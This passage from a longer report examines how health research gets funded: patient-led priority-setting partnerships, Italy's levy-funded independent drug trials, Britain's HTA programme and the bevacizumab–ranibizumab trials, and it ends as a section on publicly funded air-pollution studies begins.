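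How a funder finds its research questions also seems to matter. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier analysis, led by Iain Chalmers, of trials that British public bodies and charities funded between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the charities relied mostly on investigator-led funding, and their trials dealt mainly with drugs and with cancer or heart disease. The health departments and the National Health Service (NHS) mostly commissioned research, and their trials covered many more treatments and illnesses. But the health departments also had a health service to run, which may have broadened their interests however they funded research.

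Sally Crowe helped to set up the Alliance, so she and her colleagues were not neutral observers. A more basic limit of the comparison is that partnerships list only unanswered questions. If drug companies have already answered most questions about drugs, the remaining questions will mostly be about other things. The 59% is therefore a better guide to where patients think the next study should go than to how much they care about non-drug treatments in general.

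### Eight steps to a Top 10 and beyond

Anyone with a connection to a subject can start a partnership, including a patient, a clinician or a researcher. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, divide the process into eight steps:

1. The organisers form a steering group in which patients, carers and clinicians have equal representation. An adviser from the Alliance chairs it.
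2. The group surveys patients, carers and clinicians about what they want to know, and searches existing studies for gaps.
3. An information specialist helps to sort the replies, merge similar ones and write a long list of 40 to 70 summary questions.
4. The group removes questions that research has already answered. A second survey then cuts the list to 20 or 30.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians meet in a workshop and agree on the Top 10.
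6. The partnership publishes both the Top 10 and the longer list from the workshop.
7. It works with funders and researchers to turn the priorities into studies.
8. It keeps track of what happens.

The Alliance added the last two steps later, and they are less developed than the rest. Its one-page chart, *How does a JLA PSP work?*, puts long-term tracking under "follow up work".

Merging the replies involves a lot of judgement. According to the James Lind Alliance's *JLA Foot Health PSP Engagement Summary*, 142 patients and carers and 111 professionals sent in 609 questions about foot health. Twenty were outside the partnership's scope, and the organisers condensed the other 589 into 30 summary questions, or about 20 submissions for each. With that much merging, a specific question from one patient can easily be lost in a general one.

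In step four, a question counts as unanswered if no reliable systematic review from the last three years deals with it, or if such a review shows that the answer is still uncertain. Suppose a review pools several trials of an eczema cream and estimates that the cream multiplies the risk of a flare-up by 0.8, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.1. The question stays open because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. If the interval ran from 0.7 to 0.9, a clinician would still have to confirm that a benefit of this size matters to patients. Applying the rule takes some common sense, since an interval from 0.98 to 1.02 also includes 1, yet most people would take it as good evidence that the cream does nothing.

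In the workshop, small groups discuss and rank the remaining questions in up to three rounds. The facilitators change the groups' membership at least once and combine the rankings after each round. Everyone then meets to settle the final order. Participants take turns to speak, and the facilitators try to stop anyone from dominating. This should reduce the deference that Gibbon found at the breast cancer charity, though a patient may still find it hard to contradict a consultant.

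The Alliance also does not let commercial organisations fund a partnership directly if they could profit from the results, as *Priorities for Health and Care Research* (Crocker, Ogden and Moore, 2023) explains. This extends the idea of a firewall to the choice of research question. As worded, though, the rule would not obviously exclude a charity that takes donations from a drug company and then pays for a partnership. The James Lind Alliance's guidebook (2021) also does not list manufacturers among the groups eligible to take part, whereas they hold three seats on PCORI's board.

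Charities or other organisations involved in a partnership usually fund it. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder of British health research, pays for the Alliance's central team but doesn't normally fund the partnerships. The central team had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff in 2020.

### Counting patients and clinicians separately

Partnerships count patients' and clinicians' votes separately in the second survey because one group may greatly outnumber the other. In a hypothetical example, 900 patients and 100 clinicians each vote for one of three questions.

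| Question | Patients | Clinicians | All votes pooled | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What helps with fatigue? | 540 (60%) | 10 (10%) | 550 (55%) | 35% |
| Which exercises are safe? | 270 (30%) | 20 (20%) | 290 (29%) | 25% |
| When can patients stop the drug? | 90 (10%) | 70 (70%) | 160 (16%) | 40% |

The question about stopping the drug comes last in the pooled vote, even though 70% of clinicians chose it. It comes first if the two groups have equal weight, but each clinician's vote then counts as much as nine patients' votes. If there were instead 900 clinicians and 100 patients, the same rule would protect the patients from being outvoted.

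Real voters usually choose or rank several questions. Their votes determine only which questions reach the workshop, which has room for both groups' favourites.

### What the partnerships ask for

*Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, 2024) looked for shared themes among 515 priorities from 51 UK partnerships. The lists dated from 2016 to 2020 and covered subjects including cystic fibrosis, contraception and digital technology for mental health. The study found 89 themes that recurred in at least three partnerships and in more than one area of health.

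People often wanted comparative effectiveness research. In 37 of the 51 partnerships, at least one priority was about finding the best way to treat or manage a condition. Nine partnerships had priorities about cost-effectiveness, a kind of analysis PCORI won't fund. Quality of life came up in 38 partnerships.

Some themes that span many conditions could easily go unfunded. Mental health, for example, appeared in the priorities of twenty-one partnerships on other subjects, mostly physical illnesses, but a charity for one disease may not want to pay for research that would also help patients with twenty others. Crocker and colleagues built an interactive guide to the themes so that funders could find such overlaps. A few funders had already found some without the guide. Parkinson's UK joined Marie Curie, an end-of-life charity, and others in a call for research on incontinence, which had appeared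 on several partnerships' lists.

Crocker, Ogden and Moore also compared the 515 priorities with what British funders spent on health research in 2018. Mental health, muscle and bone conditions, and pregnancy and childbirth had a much larger share of the priorities than of the money. The reverse was true for cancer and infections. The partnerships cared more about managing illness, testing treatments and running services, while funders spent more on basic biology and the causes of disease.

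Partnerships may be concentrating on unmet need, as the paper suggests, but the comparison can't establish this. Every partnership produces about ten priorities, whether it deals with depression or excessive sweating, so a field's share of priorities depends partly on how many groups in it organised a partnership. The Alliance also used to exclude questions about the causes of disease because it thought funders already covered them, which explains some of that gap.

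### After the list

In 2020 Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many priorities had received funding. They had interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Thirteen of these people had led a partnership, and the rest were patients, researchers and a funder. Both interviewers had worked with partnerships for years, and the Alliance's staff helped them find interviewees. If anything, these ties should have made the findings more favourable, so the disappointing ones are easier to believe.

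Researchers tended to use a priority to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. The interviewers heard of nobody who had changed their research to take up a priority, or who had abandoned a subject because it was not on a list. Only a handful of the interviewees were researchers, so such cases may exist. Some researchers said that having their topic listed as a priority gave them the confidence to keep applying for a grant, and without the list their studies might not have happened.

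In *More than a Top 10*, an earlier report on the same interviews, Staley and Crowe (2019) warn that funders as well as researchers may cite priorities to justify what they had already decided to do. Some interviewees worried that applicants would game the lists by fitting a favourite project under a broad heading. Charities that fund research relied on patient reviewers to catch this but did not know how well that worked.

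Many partnerships stalled after publishing their priorities. Their funding had ended, the organisers were tired, and persuading funders took different skills from running a workshop. The Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences at Oxford, which led the project, says people were often unsure who owned the finished list. Support from a strong charity helped a great deal. One interviewee had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. The eczema partnership had a patient society to keep pressing its case, but no organisation existed for cellulitis, and that partnership lost momentum.

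Priorities also changed meaning when funders interpreted them. The partnership on young people's mental health wanted to know how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Funders thought the question was about how parents' own mental illness affects their children, on which there was already plenty of research. Another funder wrote a call for proposals without consulting the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could design a study to fit, so the question went unfunded.

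Patients can correct such mistakes if they stay involved. When the NIHR responded to a priority about continence problems in disabled children, it asked for a survey of what the NHS was doing. Parents working with one group of applicants pointed out that this would miss everything families did for themselves. The applicants added what families did to their application and won the funding, and two of the parents became co-investigators. Yet few of the partnerships covered in the interviews had included patients when turning priorities into research questions.

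Sometimes there were too few researchers to do the work. Several calls based on a Top 10 drew a poor response, and the organisers concluded that the field lacked either the skills or the interest. The MS Society, a British charity for people with multiple sclerosis, dealt with this by working with research groups to plan a clinical trial, which an American charity eventually funded.

A few partnerships reported concrete results. The mild to moderate hearing loss partnership counted nine funded projects on its priorities, including studentships, reviews and a feasibility study. The tinnitus partnership noticed there were no clinical guidelines for children with the condition and brought professionals together to write some. Clinicians said that listening to patients' concerns had changed how they practised. These benefits matter, but a hospital could get some of them without a list of research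 priorities, by letting its doctors and patients talk to each other.

### Where the money went in childhood cancer

*Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count so far. The partnership had produced 23 priorities, ten of which made up its main list. Its organisers then met representatives of 16 funders, most of whom believed they were already funding roughly what they should, and Bish and colleagues checked whether they were.

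They identified 66 organisations that might have funded relevant research, searched the public databases of three and wrote to the other 63. Of those 63, 27 sent details of their grants, 19 had funded nothing relevant, and 17 declined or did not reply. They found 452 studies funded between January 2020 and July 2025, worth £112.9m in all. One researcher read the abstracts and matched each study's main and secondary aims to the priorities. A second researcher independently coded a random 20%, and the two agreed on 88% of the matches.

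The table shows eight of the 23 priorities. A study could count towards more than one of them, so the sums overlap.

| Priority | In the children's own top five | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More effective and kinder treatments | No | 365 | £94.2m |
| 2. Causes and prevention | Yes | 73 | £16.6m |
| 3. Psychological, practical and financial support | No | 8 | £0.7m |
| 4. Faster diagnosis and start of treatment | Yes | 15 | £2.6m |
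| 5. Preventing and detecting relapse | No | 44 | £9.6m |
| 6. A better experience of hospital | Yes | 0 | £0 |
| 9. Treatment closer to home | Yes | 3 | £0.2m |
| 11. Emotional support | Yes | 3 | £0.4m |

Five of the 23 priorities attracted no studies. Besides the experience of hospital, these were the move from child to adult services, the wellbeing of staff, the long-term effects of additional medicines such as antibiotics and painkillers, and the Hickman line, a tube that can stay in a child's vein for months.

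Studies that dealt at least partly with the first priority received 83% of all the money, but that priority is so broad that almost any work on treatment fits it. All 452 studies matched at least one priority, so the list did little to separate wanted research from the rest. About 85% of the studies under the first priority were pre-clinical, such as work on how tumours develop or resist drugs. This work may eventually lead to kinder treatments, but it is far removed from a trial testing whether children can safely have less chemotherapy.

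The sums are also weak evidence of neglect without an estimate of what each answer would cost. A study of children's information needs costs less than developing a new drug, so equal spending would make no sense. A priority with no studies is harder to excuse, but funders may have turned proposals down or nobody may have submitted any, and a count of successful grants cannot distinguish between the two. Some of these priorities may also need little research. The question about hospital mentions better food, internet access and toys, which a hospital could provide without waiting for a study.

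The count also cannot show what the partnership changed. The period begins in 2020, when the organisers were only starting to collect questions, so some of the grants are older than the list. Bish and colleagues left out grants for infrastructure and may have missed some small charities. Their work would be most valuable as a baseline, and they suggest repeating it every five years.

Bish and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found similar gaps in other fields. In type 1 diabetes, a 2017 comparison found no funding for research on the psychological and social effects of living with the disease. A 2025 review of research on chronic fatigue syndrome found only limited overlap with its partnership's priorities.

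Palliative care is one field where researchers have checked funding against the priorities twice. Marie Curie's first count, in 2017, found that several priorities had little or no funding. By its second, in 2023, some money had gone to the field's 11 main priorities, but not in the order of importance that patients and clinicians had given them. The top priority, care outside working hours, ranked ninth of the 11 for direct funding. Research moved somewhat toward the priorities, but without a comparison field nobody can say how much of the change was due to the list.

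### Whose priorities

The childhood cancer figures are also relevant to the complaint that participants are unrepresentative. Children's first priority, a better experience of hospital, ranked only sixth overall. Emotional support was in the children's top five but not in the overall Top 10. The combined group's first priority, which also received the most funding, was not in the children's top five.

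The adults were not necessarily wrong, since a parent may reasonably care more about survival than about visiting hours. But this evidence shows that "the patients' priorities" depend on which patients a partnership asks and how much weight it gives them. Partnerships recruit through charities, clinics and online surveys, which are likely to miss people who are very ill, short of time or not in contact with a charity or clinic. The analysis of the 515 priorities found that only 0.5% of the wider set they belonged to concerned a particular ethnic group. That might reflect who took part, or participants might have preferred questions relevant to everyone.

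A partnership is best judged against the usual alternative, in which researchers and funders choose the questions without asking patients. A few hundred volunteers are still a narrow group, but they include people who live with the disease and people who treat it. Every partnership that finished in 2019 or later also published its protocol, so critics can see how it planned to reach its list. It is harder to check what people originally asked, because most partnerships don't publish all the submissions.

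Another worry is that patients may shift the focus of research away from basic science. *Public priorities for osteoporosis and fracture research* lists this among the assumptions behind a reluctance to consult patients, along with the belief that researchers are best placed to set priorities. The worry has some basis. One academic interviewed by Staley and colleagues pointed out that some basic questions would never come up in a partnership but could be crucial to medical progress. Under 1% of the priorities in Crocker, Ogden and Moore's report concerned the normal workings of the body.

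This is a good reason not to let the lists decide everything, and no funder seems to do so. None of the charities interviewed funded only listed priorities. In childhood cancer, three-quarters of the funded studies were pre-clinical, so patients' priorities were not a threat to basic research.

### Lyme disease

The partnerships work best when researchers accept that the questions are worth asking. Many researchers did not accept this for Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Doctors and patients disagree about what causes chronic Lyme disease, the name some use for long-lasting symptoms, and how to treat it. Lyme Disease Action, a patient organisation, led a partnership on the subject but could not recruit a single clinical researcher to its steering group. Its leader said that some researchers seemed to feel the exercise "shouldn't even be happening".

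Seven years later, in 2019, no research in the UK had addressed any of the partnership's priorities, although there had been some interest abroad. Staley and colleagues conclude that a partnership cannot by itself resolve a long-standing dispute among researchers.

The researchers may have refused to protect their own view of the disease from awkward questions, which would make this a particularly stubborn case of undone science. Or they may have declined because they thought the questions rested on a mistaken idea of the illness, and that joining would lend that idea credibility. The account comes from the patients' side, and the researchers may well have described the refusal differently.

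The Alliance's method offers no way to choose between these readings. Its evidence check shows whether anyone has answered a question, not whether the question makes sense. Disputed questions are also the most likely to pass, because few researchers will have studied them. Including researchers would have helped, if only to find a question that both sides thought a study could settle. For example, a trial can test whether a treatment relieves symptoms even when doctors disagree about what causes them.

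A funder with its own budget might also have helped by commissioning such a trial. It would still have needed qualified applicants, and researchers who wouldn't sit on a committee might not have wanted the grant either.

### A list without a budget

The partnerships' most obvious weakness is that they have no budget. A partnership can spend many months consulting hundreds of people and then find that no funder considers the result its responsibility. The funders whom Staley and colleagues interviewed said that a Top 10 was one of many influences, alongside their remit, current policy and the views of their review panels.

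But a partnership costs far less than a trial, and companies have less reason to fight a list of questions than a finding that threatens their sales. A list can also influence much larger budgets than the Alliance could hope to have, most easily when the organisation leading the partnership funds research. Some charities built the priorities into their strategy, issued funding calls on particular topics or asked applicants to tick a box if their project addressed a priority. One charity leader said that the list had given the organisation grounds to set priorities with researchers, and that its trustees now expected reports on progress.

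Even then, there is little evidence that the partnerships led to research that would not have happened otherwise. The breathing-exercise trial is one of the better examples, because a senior figure in the field said the subject would not otherwise have stood out. Most of the other successes are studies that addressed a priority, and some of those would have happened anyway. For stronger evidence, evaluators would need to compare how funding changed after a list appeared with how it changed in similar fields that had no partnership. They would also need to look at rejected applications to learn whether the field lacked money or proposals.

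The NIHR now has a standing call for studies based on the partnerships' priorities, and Bish and colleagues welcome it. The call gives researchers a reason to read the lists before they plan a study, and offers a way to get public funding for the priorities without relying on a rich charity. But researchers still choose which priorities to take up, so the questions that nobody wants to study could remain unfunded.

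## Public and levy-funded trials of drugs

Some public funders pay for drug trials that manufacturers have reason to avoid. Italy funds them through a levy on drug companies' promotional spending. Britain and the United States have paid for such trials from general public budgets, including two that compared an expensive eye drug with a cheap one from the same developer.

### A levy on promotion

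The Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) regulates drugs and decides which of them the national health service will pay for. Under a 2003 law, drug companies operating in Italy pay 5% of their yearly promotional spending into a national fund, part of which supports research. The companies have no say in which studies their money supports. De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), in *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*, report that companies now pay a further 2%.

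The first three calls for proposals, from 2005 to 2007, funded 151 studies for about €78m, according to Liberati, Traversa and colleagues in *Feasibility and challenges of independent research on drugs*. The total reached 207 studies and almost €100m after five calls, and 282 studies after nine calls, in 2018, so the first three calls funded more than half of the studies.

AIFA chooses the themes and researchers propose the studies, so the programme falls between commissioned and investigator-led funding. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* lists four broad aims: comparing medicines, studying rare diseases, improving how doctors use existing treatments, and checking safety. Individual calls are narrower. PRP Channel's *Al via il bando AIFA 2018* (2019) reports that the 2018 call covered rare diseases, comparative trials and CAR-T cells (immune cells engineered to attack cancer).

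AIFA's €20m call for research on antibiotic resistance and precision medicine lists 13 topics (AIFA, 2025). One is using genetic tests to decide which drugs a patient on many medicines could stop taking, a question of little interest to the companies that sell those drugs. AIFA limits each study to €1m and three years, which rules out a trial on the scale of PCORI's $18.2m aspirin trial.

The call also requires that neither the lead researcher nor any participating hospital have a financial stake in the company that makes the drug. Private money can still pay for the drugs used in a trial, so a manufacturer could influence which studies are affordable.

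### What the Italian studies produced

GIMBE, an Italian foundation for evidence-based medicine, worked with AIFA to trace the first 207 projects. Tognaccini (2016) reports in *La ricerca indipendente?* that researchers had finished 124 of them, abandoned 44 and never started three, while 36 were still under way. Researchers had not published full results for 22 of the 124 finished projects, so about half of the 207 were both complete and published.

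AIFA had paid €9.6m to the abandoned studies and €4.7m to the unpublished ones, together about a seventh of the programme's money. Failure to recruit enough patients was the largest single cause, accounting for €3.4m. Another €1.3m went to studies that could not obtain the drug or the placebo, a particular risk when the manufacturer isn't running the trial. Studies took an average of 515 days to start after AIFA approved the grant.

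GIMBE called this money wasted. Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016) disagree in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*. They argue that stopping a study did not waste public funds, because AIFA paid in instalments and institutions had to return what they had not committed. Refunds limit the loss, but the money already spent on an abandoned study may still have produced nothing useful to doctors. Giuseppe Traversa was also defending his own record, since Tognaccini names him as one of the people who managed the programme when the problems arose.

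Of 62 rare-disease studies that AIFA funded between 2005 and 2007, 39 (63%) had produced a publication by November 2015. His team compares this with a group of 894 trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, of which 59% reached full publication. AIFA's studies seem to have had about as much trouble reaching publication as other clinical trials.

Some public and levy-funded trials answered questions that a company was unlikely to ask. One compared two treatment targets, which nobody can patent, in 365 people with polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the body makes too many red blood cells. Doctors kept red cells below 45% of blood volume in one group and between 45% and 50% in the other. The second group had almost four times the rate of cardiovascular deaths and major clots.

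Another trial compared two forms of factor VIII, the clotting protein that people with haemophilia A lack. Patients who received the expensive form, made in engineered cells, were more likely to develop antibodies that blocked it than those who received the form made from donated plasma. Traversa and colleagues suggest that switching to the plasma form could save Italy more in a year than the whole rare-disease programme cost. Their figures imply a saving of up to €200m × 80% × 30% = €48m, against €13.7m for the programme. But the realistic saving is a good deal smaller, because the trial enrolled only previously untreated patients, while much of the spending presumably goes on people who have used factor VIII for years.

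In at least one case, AIFA acted directly on the result of a study it had funded. After a small study of low-dose rituximab for a blood-vessel disease linked to hepatitis C, it let the health service provide that dose to all patients with the condition. Most research funders lack the authority to do this.

### Why the calls became irregular

AIFA ran a call every year from 2005 to 2008, but the programme then slowed. The fifth call came in 2009 or 2010 (the sources disagree). The sixth came in 2012, but AIFA did not settle its results until March 2016.

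A shrinking budget was part of the trouble. Tognaccini reports that yearly research funding fell from about €35m in 2005 to under €10m in 2009, and an AIFA official attributed the fall to lower promotional spending by companies. A levy of this kind makes the research budget depend on how much companies spend on marketing, which is unrelated to how many questions need an answer.

Yet GIMBE (2015) cites a parliamentary question which revealed that AIFA had never used some €38m of the fund for 2010 to 2015. Earmarking protected the fund from other claims on the budget, but it did not ensure that the agency ran a call for proposals.

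Traversa and colleagues suggest two other reasons: doubts about the quality of independent research, and impatience. The median rare-disease study took 74 months from contract to publication, so anyone judging the programme after three or four years would have seen few published results. Part of the delay comes from measuring serious outcomes. In the earlier *Gli ostacoli da superare nella ricerca clinica sui farmaci*, Traversa (2009) explains that companies often measure substitutes because these occur sooner and more often. He cites a review of heart treatments in which the average benefit was 8% when trials counted deaths and 33% when they counted milder events.

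The pause is a rough test of whether other funders would have paid for the studies AIFA supported. The number of non-profit trials fell markedly from 2009 (Regione Emilia-Romagna, 2012), at about the time AIFA in effect stopped its funding, which suggests that they would not have. But AIFA's first five calls had supported about 41 studies each, while non-profit bodies sponsored about 276 Italian drug trials a year between 2008 and 2012. The halt in AIFA's funding can therefore explain only part of a large fall, and the financial crisis, which began in those years, may also have contributed.

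In March 2016 AIFA's president promised a call every year, according to AIFA's *Conferenza Nazionale GIMBE 2016* (2016). AIFA issued calls for 2016, 2017 and 2018 but did not keep issuing them every year. In May 2026 AIFA's list of procedures (2026) described the calls as periodic but impossible to schedule.

Researchers still apply for the money. They submitted 100 proposals to a 2025 call on rare diseases, and in June 2026 AIFA (2026) chose 19 of them, worth €17.6m. That call was for developing treatments, including new uses for old drugs, which is quite different from running the head-to-head trials that companies avoid. The €20m call on antibiotic resistance and precision medicine attracted 107 proposals, but AIFA was still validating it 17 months after setting the money aside.

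### How Britain commissions a trial

Britain's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which began in 1993 and is now part of the NIHR, gives the funder more control over the research question. Its staff collect suggestions from patients, clinicians and health officials, draw on the James Lind Alliance's priority lists, and look for gaps in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. Committees that include clinicians and members of the public then decide which questions matter most to the NHS.

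Staff write a brief for each chosen question, specifying the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes to measure. The programme advertises the brief, research teams submit competing proposals, and a separate committee picks the best one. Researchers can also propose their own ideas through a second stream.

The programme funded a trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face. Doctors were unsure whether to prescribe prednisolone, a cheap steroid, or aciclovir, an antiviral drug. Researchers in Scotland recruited 551 patients and found that 83% of those who took prednisolone had recovered after three months, compared with 64% of those who did not. Aciclovir made no useful difference. Both drugs were long out of patent, so no manufacturer had much to gain from the trial.

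The HTA programme has done better than AIFA's early calls at getting results published. It prints full reports in its own journal whatever the result, and holds back part of the funding until researchers submit their report. About 98% of the studies due to report from 2002 onwards did so. AIFA adopted a similar rule in its 2012 call, which made the last instalment of funding depend on journal publication.

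The effects of the HTA research are harder to determine. When evaluators surveyed the programme's lead researchers for a 2007 report, about three-quarters said their project had influenced policy and about four in ten said it had changed what clinicians or patients did. These figures are self-reported. The clearest effects came from reviews produced for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS. NICE had requested each review to make a particular decision, so it already planned to use the findings.

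In 2015 RAND Europe, a research institute, estimated that ten of the programme's studies would bring a net benefit of about £3bn if the NHS fully applied their findings. Just 12% of that would cover the cost of the whole programme from 1993 to 2012. But RAND chose studies likely to show large benefits, and the £3bn is a potential gain rather than an observed one. The estimate shows that a few good trials can justify a large programme, provided that their results are used.

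### Two drugs from one company

The HTA programme also paid for IVAN, a trial of treatments for wet age-related macular degeneration. In this disease, leaking blood vessels damage the centre of the retina and can destroy the sight needed for reading. The drugs bevacizumab (Avastin) and ranibizumab (Lucentis) block VEGF, a protein that makes these vessels grow.

Genentech, an American company that now belongs to Roche, developed bevacizumab, which it sold for cancer, and ranibizumab, which it sold for eye disease. Novartis sold ranibizumab outside the United States. Eye doctors had noticed that a tiny amount of bevacizumab also seemed to work in the eye. *Cost-effectiveness of ranibizumab for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* (Hurley, Matthews and Guymer, 2008) put the price of a dose at $1,950 for ranibizumab and $50 for bevacizumab.

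In the invented drug trial, the firm risked losing sales to a rival's product, but here the competing drug was the company's own, sold at about one-fortieth of the price. A trial showing that ranibizumab was clearly better might have brought back patients whose doctors had switched them to the cheaper drug, but a finding that the two worked equally well would have put most of ranibizumab's sales at risk.

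Public funders in the United States and Britain supported trials comparing bevacizumab with ranibizumab. The National Eye Institute, part of NIH, funded CATT, which enrolled 1,208 American patients. IVAN treated 610 patients in Britain. The other two head-to-head trials listed in *A Safety Review and Meta-Analyses of Bevacizumab and Ranibizumab* had 120 and 28 patients.

Both trials tested monthly injections and injections given only when the disease was active. The table gives CATT's results after a year. The letters and injection counts come from *Individualized Treatment of Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, and CATT's prices of $2,000 and $50 a dose come from *Treatment Options for Age-Related Macular Degeneration*.

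| Treatment | Extra letters read on an eye chart | Average injections | Drug cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranibizumab, monthly | 8.5 | 11.7 | $23,400 |
| Bevacizumab, monthly | 8.0 | 11.9 | $595 |
| Ranibizumab, as needed | 6.8 | 6.9 | $13,800 |
| Bevacizumab, as needed | 5.9 | 7.7 | $385 |

With monthly treatment, ranibizumab cost $22,805 more and gained patients an average of half a letter, a difference that could easily be chance.

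Ranibizumab, the more expensive drug, dried the retina better than bevacizumab. *Antivascular Endothelial Growth Factor Agents for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* reports that four weeks after the first injection, 27.5% of patients on ranibizumab had no fluid in the retina, compared with 17.3% on bevacizumab. A sponsor that had chosen fluid as the main outcome could have declared the more expensive drug better, even though patients saw about equally well on either.

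CATT was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one treatment is worse than another by more than a set margin. Its margin was five letters, or one line on the chart, and bevacizumab met it at each schedule. IVAN used a stricter margin of 3.5 letters. After two years, its patients on bevacizumab scored 1.37 letters worse on average, with a confidence interval from 3.75 letters worse to 1.01 better. The interval exceeded the margin by a quarter of a letter, so IVAN was officially inconclusive. The same result would have met CATT's margin, so the two trials' results differ much less than their formal conclusions suggest.

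### The safety dispute

Safety was harder to settle. In CATT's first year, 24.1% of patients on bevacizumab had a serious medical problem outside the eye, usually one that put them in hospital, compared with 19.1% of those on ranibizumab. If bevacizumab caused the whole difference, about one extra patient in 20 would have such a problem each year, which could outweigh a large saving.

*Antivascular Endothelial Growth Factor Agents for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* points out that CATT's patients were very old, so many were bound to go to hospital. Their age explains why both rates were high, but not why they differed, since randomisation should have made the two groups similar in age. A better reason for doubt is that most of the extra problems were not the kind doctors associate with blocking VEGF. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 2% to 3% of patients in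 every group.

Neither trial was large enough to rule out a small increase in such events. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 patients on each drug (for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level), and CATT had about 600. A 2014 Cochrane review combined nine trials that industry had not sponsored, with a total of 3,665 patients. Serious problems were an estimated 8% more common with bevacizumab, with an interval from 10% less common to 31% more common. This makes a large difference in safety unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

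### Who could act on the answer

Every health system had much the same evidence from the trials, but only some had anyone with both the power and a reason to act on it.

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved (off-label) use, and Medicare paid for bevacizumab injected into the eye. By 2008 most Medicare patients treated with bevacizumab or ranibizumab were already getting bevacizumab, so CATT, like ADAPTABLE later, mainly supported what doctors were doing. Doctors were choosing the cheaper drug even though the payment rules gave them little reason to. Medicare generally paid them a drug's average selling price plus 6%, and the 6% comes to about $120 on a $2,000 dose and $3 on a $50 one.

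Regulators could not add the eye disease to bevacizumab's label themselves, because a company has to apply for that and Roche had no commercial reason to do so. The European Commission first approved a version of bevacizumab made for the eye in 2024, from another firm, Outlook Therapeutics. Until then, hospitals and pharmacies had to divide vials sold for cancer treatment into doses for the eye, which risks contamination. In 2011, contaminated syringes from a single pharmacy caused serious eye infections in a dozen patients in Florida.

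In Europe the companies could also rely on the law on off-label use. Italy's health service could normally pay for an off-label drug only if no approved alternative existed, and ranibizumab was one. In 2014 Italy's competition authority fined Roche and Novartis about €180m for colluding to exaggerate the dangers of using bevacizumab in the eye, which both companies denied. Parliament changed the payment rule that year, and AIFA added bevacizumab to the list of drugs the health service would cover. Novartis challenged that arrangement too, but in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that European law did not forbid it. AIFA had approved low-dose rituximab with far less trouble, as no company had a comparable market to defend in that case.

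England moved slowly even though it had its own trial and a single public health service. NICE had recommended ranibizumab in 2008, and NHS doctors were wary of using an unlicensed treatment when a licensed one was available. In 2017 twelve local NHS purchasing bodies in the north of England decided to offer patients the option of bevacizumab. Bayer, which sold a third drug for the disease, and Novartis took them to court. NICE's 2018 guideline found no clinically significant difference in effectiveness or safety between the drugs, but the companies pursued the case until they lost in the Court of Appeal in 2020, seven years after IVAN's two-year results.

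The purchasers could have asked for a ruling on off-label use while IVAN was still recruiting, since the legal question did not depend on which drug did better. Before the first patient enrols, a funder planning such a trial should find out whether buyers are free to use the cheaper treatment.

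## Publicly funded studies of pollutants and chemicals

Exposure research, the study of what pollutants or chemicals people take in and how these affect their health, relies heavily on public money. Drug companies can recover research costs from buyers, and a large insurer may gain enough from a trial to pay for one, but no one stands to gain in the same way from studying the dirty air people breathe.

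### Slow harm and scattered victims

Most pollution works slowly and adds only a little to each person's risk. Suppose that 100 people would normally die each year in a town of 10,000, and that air pollution raises the number to 110 (the figures are invented). Chance typically moves such a count by about its square root, which is 10, so one year's deaths would not reveal the effect. Over 15 years the extra deaths add up to 150, while chance moves the total by only about 39. The effect is then detectable, but only if somebody has counted deaths for all 15 years and recorded who smoked, so that smoking can be ruled out as the cause.

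No single resident has reason to pay for such a study. The owner of the local power plant could afford it and knows best what the plant emits, but would have to pay for filters or lawsuits if the study found harm.

Companies fund exposure research when they expect the results to be useful to them. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco* describes a 1992 proposal by a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds for a nationwide survey of exposure to secondhand smoke. He intended the industry to use the survey against any rule requiring smoke-free workplaces. Such a survey can produce accurate measurements, but its sponsors have chosen the question with a particular answer in mind.

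### The Harvard Six Cities study

In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and American power plants seemed likely to burn more coal, which is much dirtier. Nobody knew how that would affect people's health. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on air pollution, had run its own health studies, but criticism of their design and reporting discouraged it from doing more. David Rall, director of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the NIH, then invited proposals for a long-term study. Benjamin Ferris and Frank Speizer of Harvard proposed following adults and schoolchildren in six cities.

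The study had both public and industry funding. Douglas Dockery, one of its leaders, recalls in *Synergy of Biostatistics and Epidemiology in Air Pollution Health Effects Studies* that NIEHS, the EPA and the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, supported the work through several five-year grant cycles. The utilities' contribution suggests that companies will sometimes help pay for research that could harm their interests, at least when the results are still unknown and a public body has already decided to pursue it.

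The team chose two places with fairly clean air (Portage in Wisconsin and Topeka in Kansas), two with dirty air (Steubenville in Ohio and Kingston in Tennessee) and two in between (St Louis and Watertown, Massachusetts). According to *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, they sampled adults at random between 1974 and 1977, asked about smoking, education and illness, and tested their lungs. They also measured the air in the cities and inside people's homes.

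At first the researchers wanted to know whether air pollution speeds up the loss of lung function in adults and slows lung growth in children. They expected sulphur dioxide to be the main cause. The study became famous for a result that came almost two decades later, when they counted deaths among 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years. A funder that wanted results within three years, as AIFA does, would not have obtained this finding.

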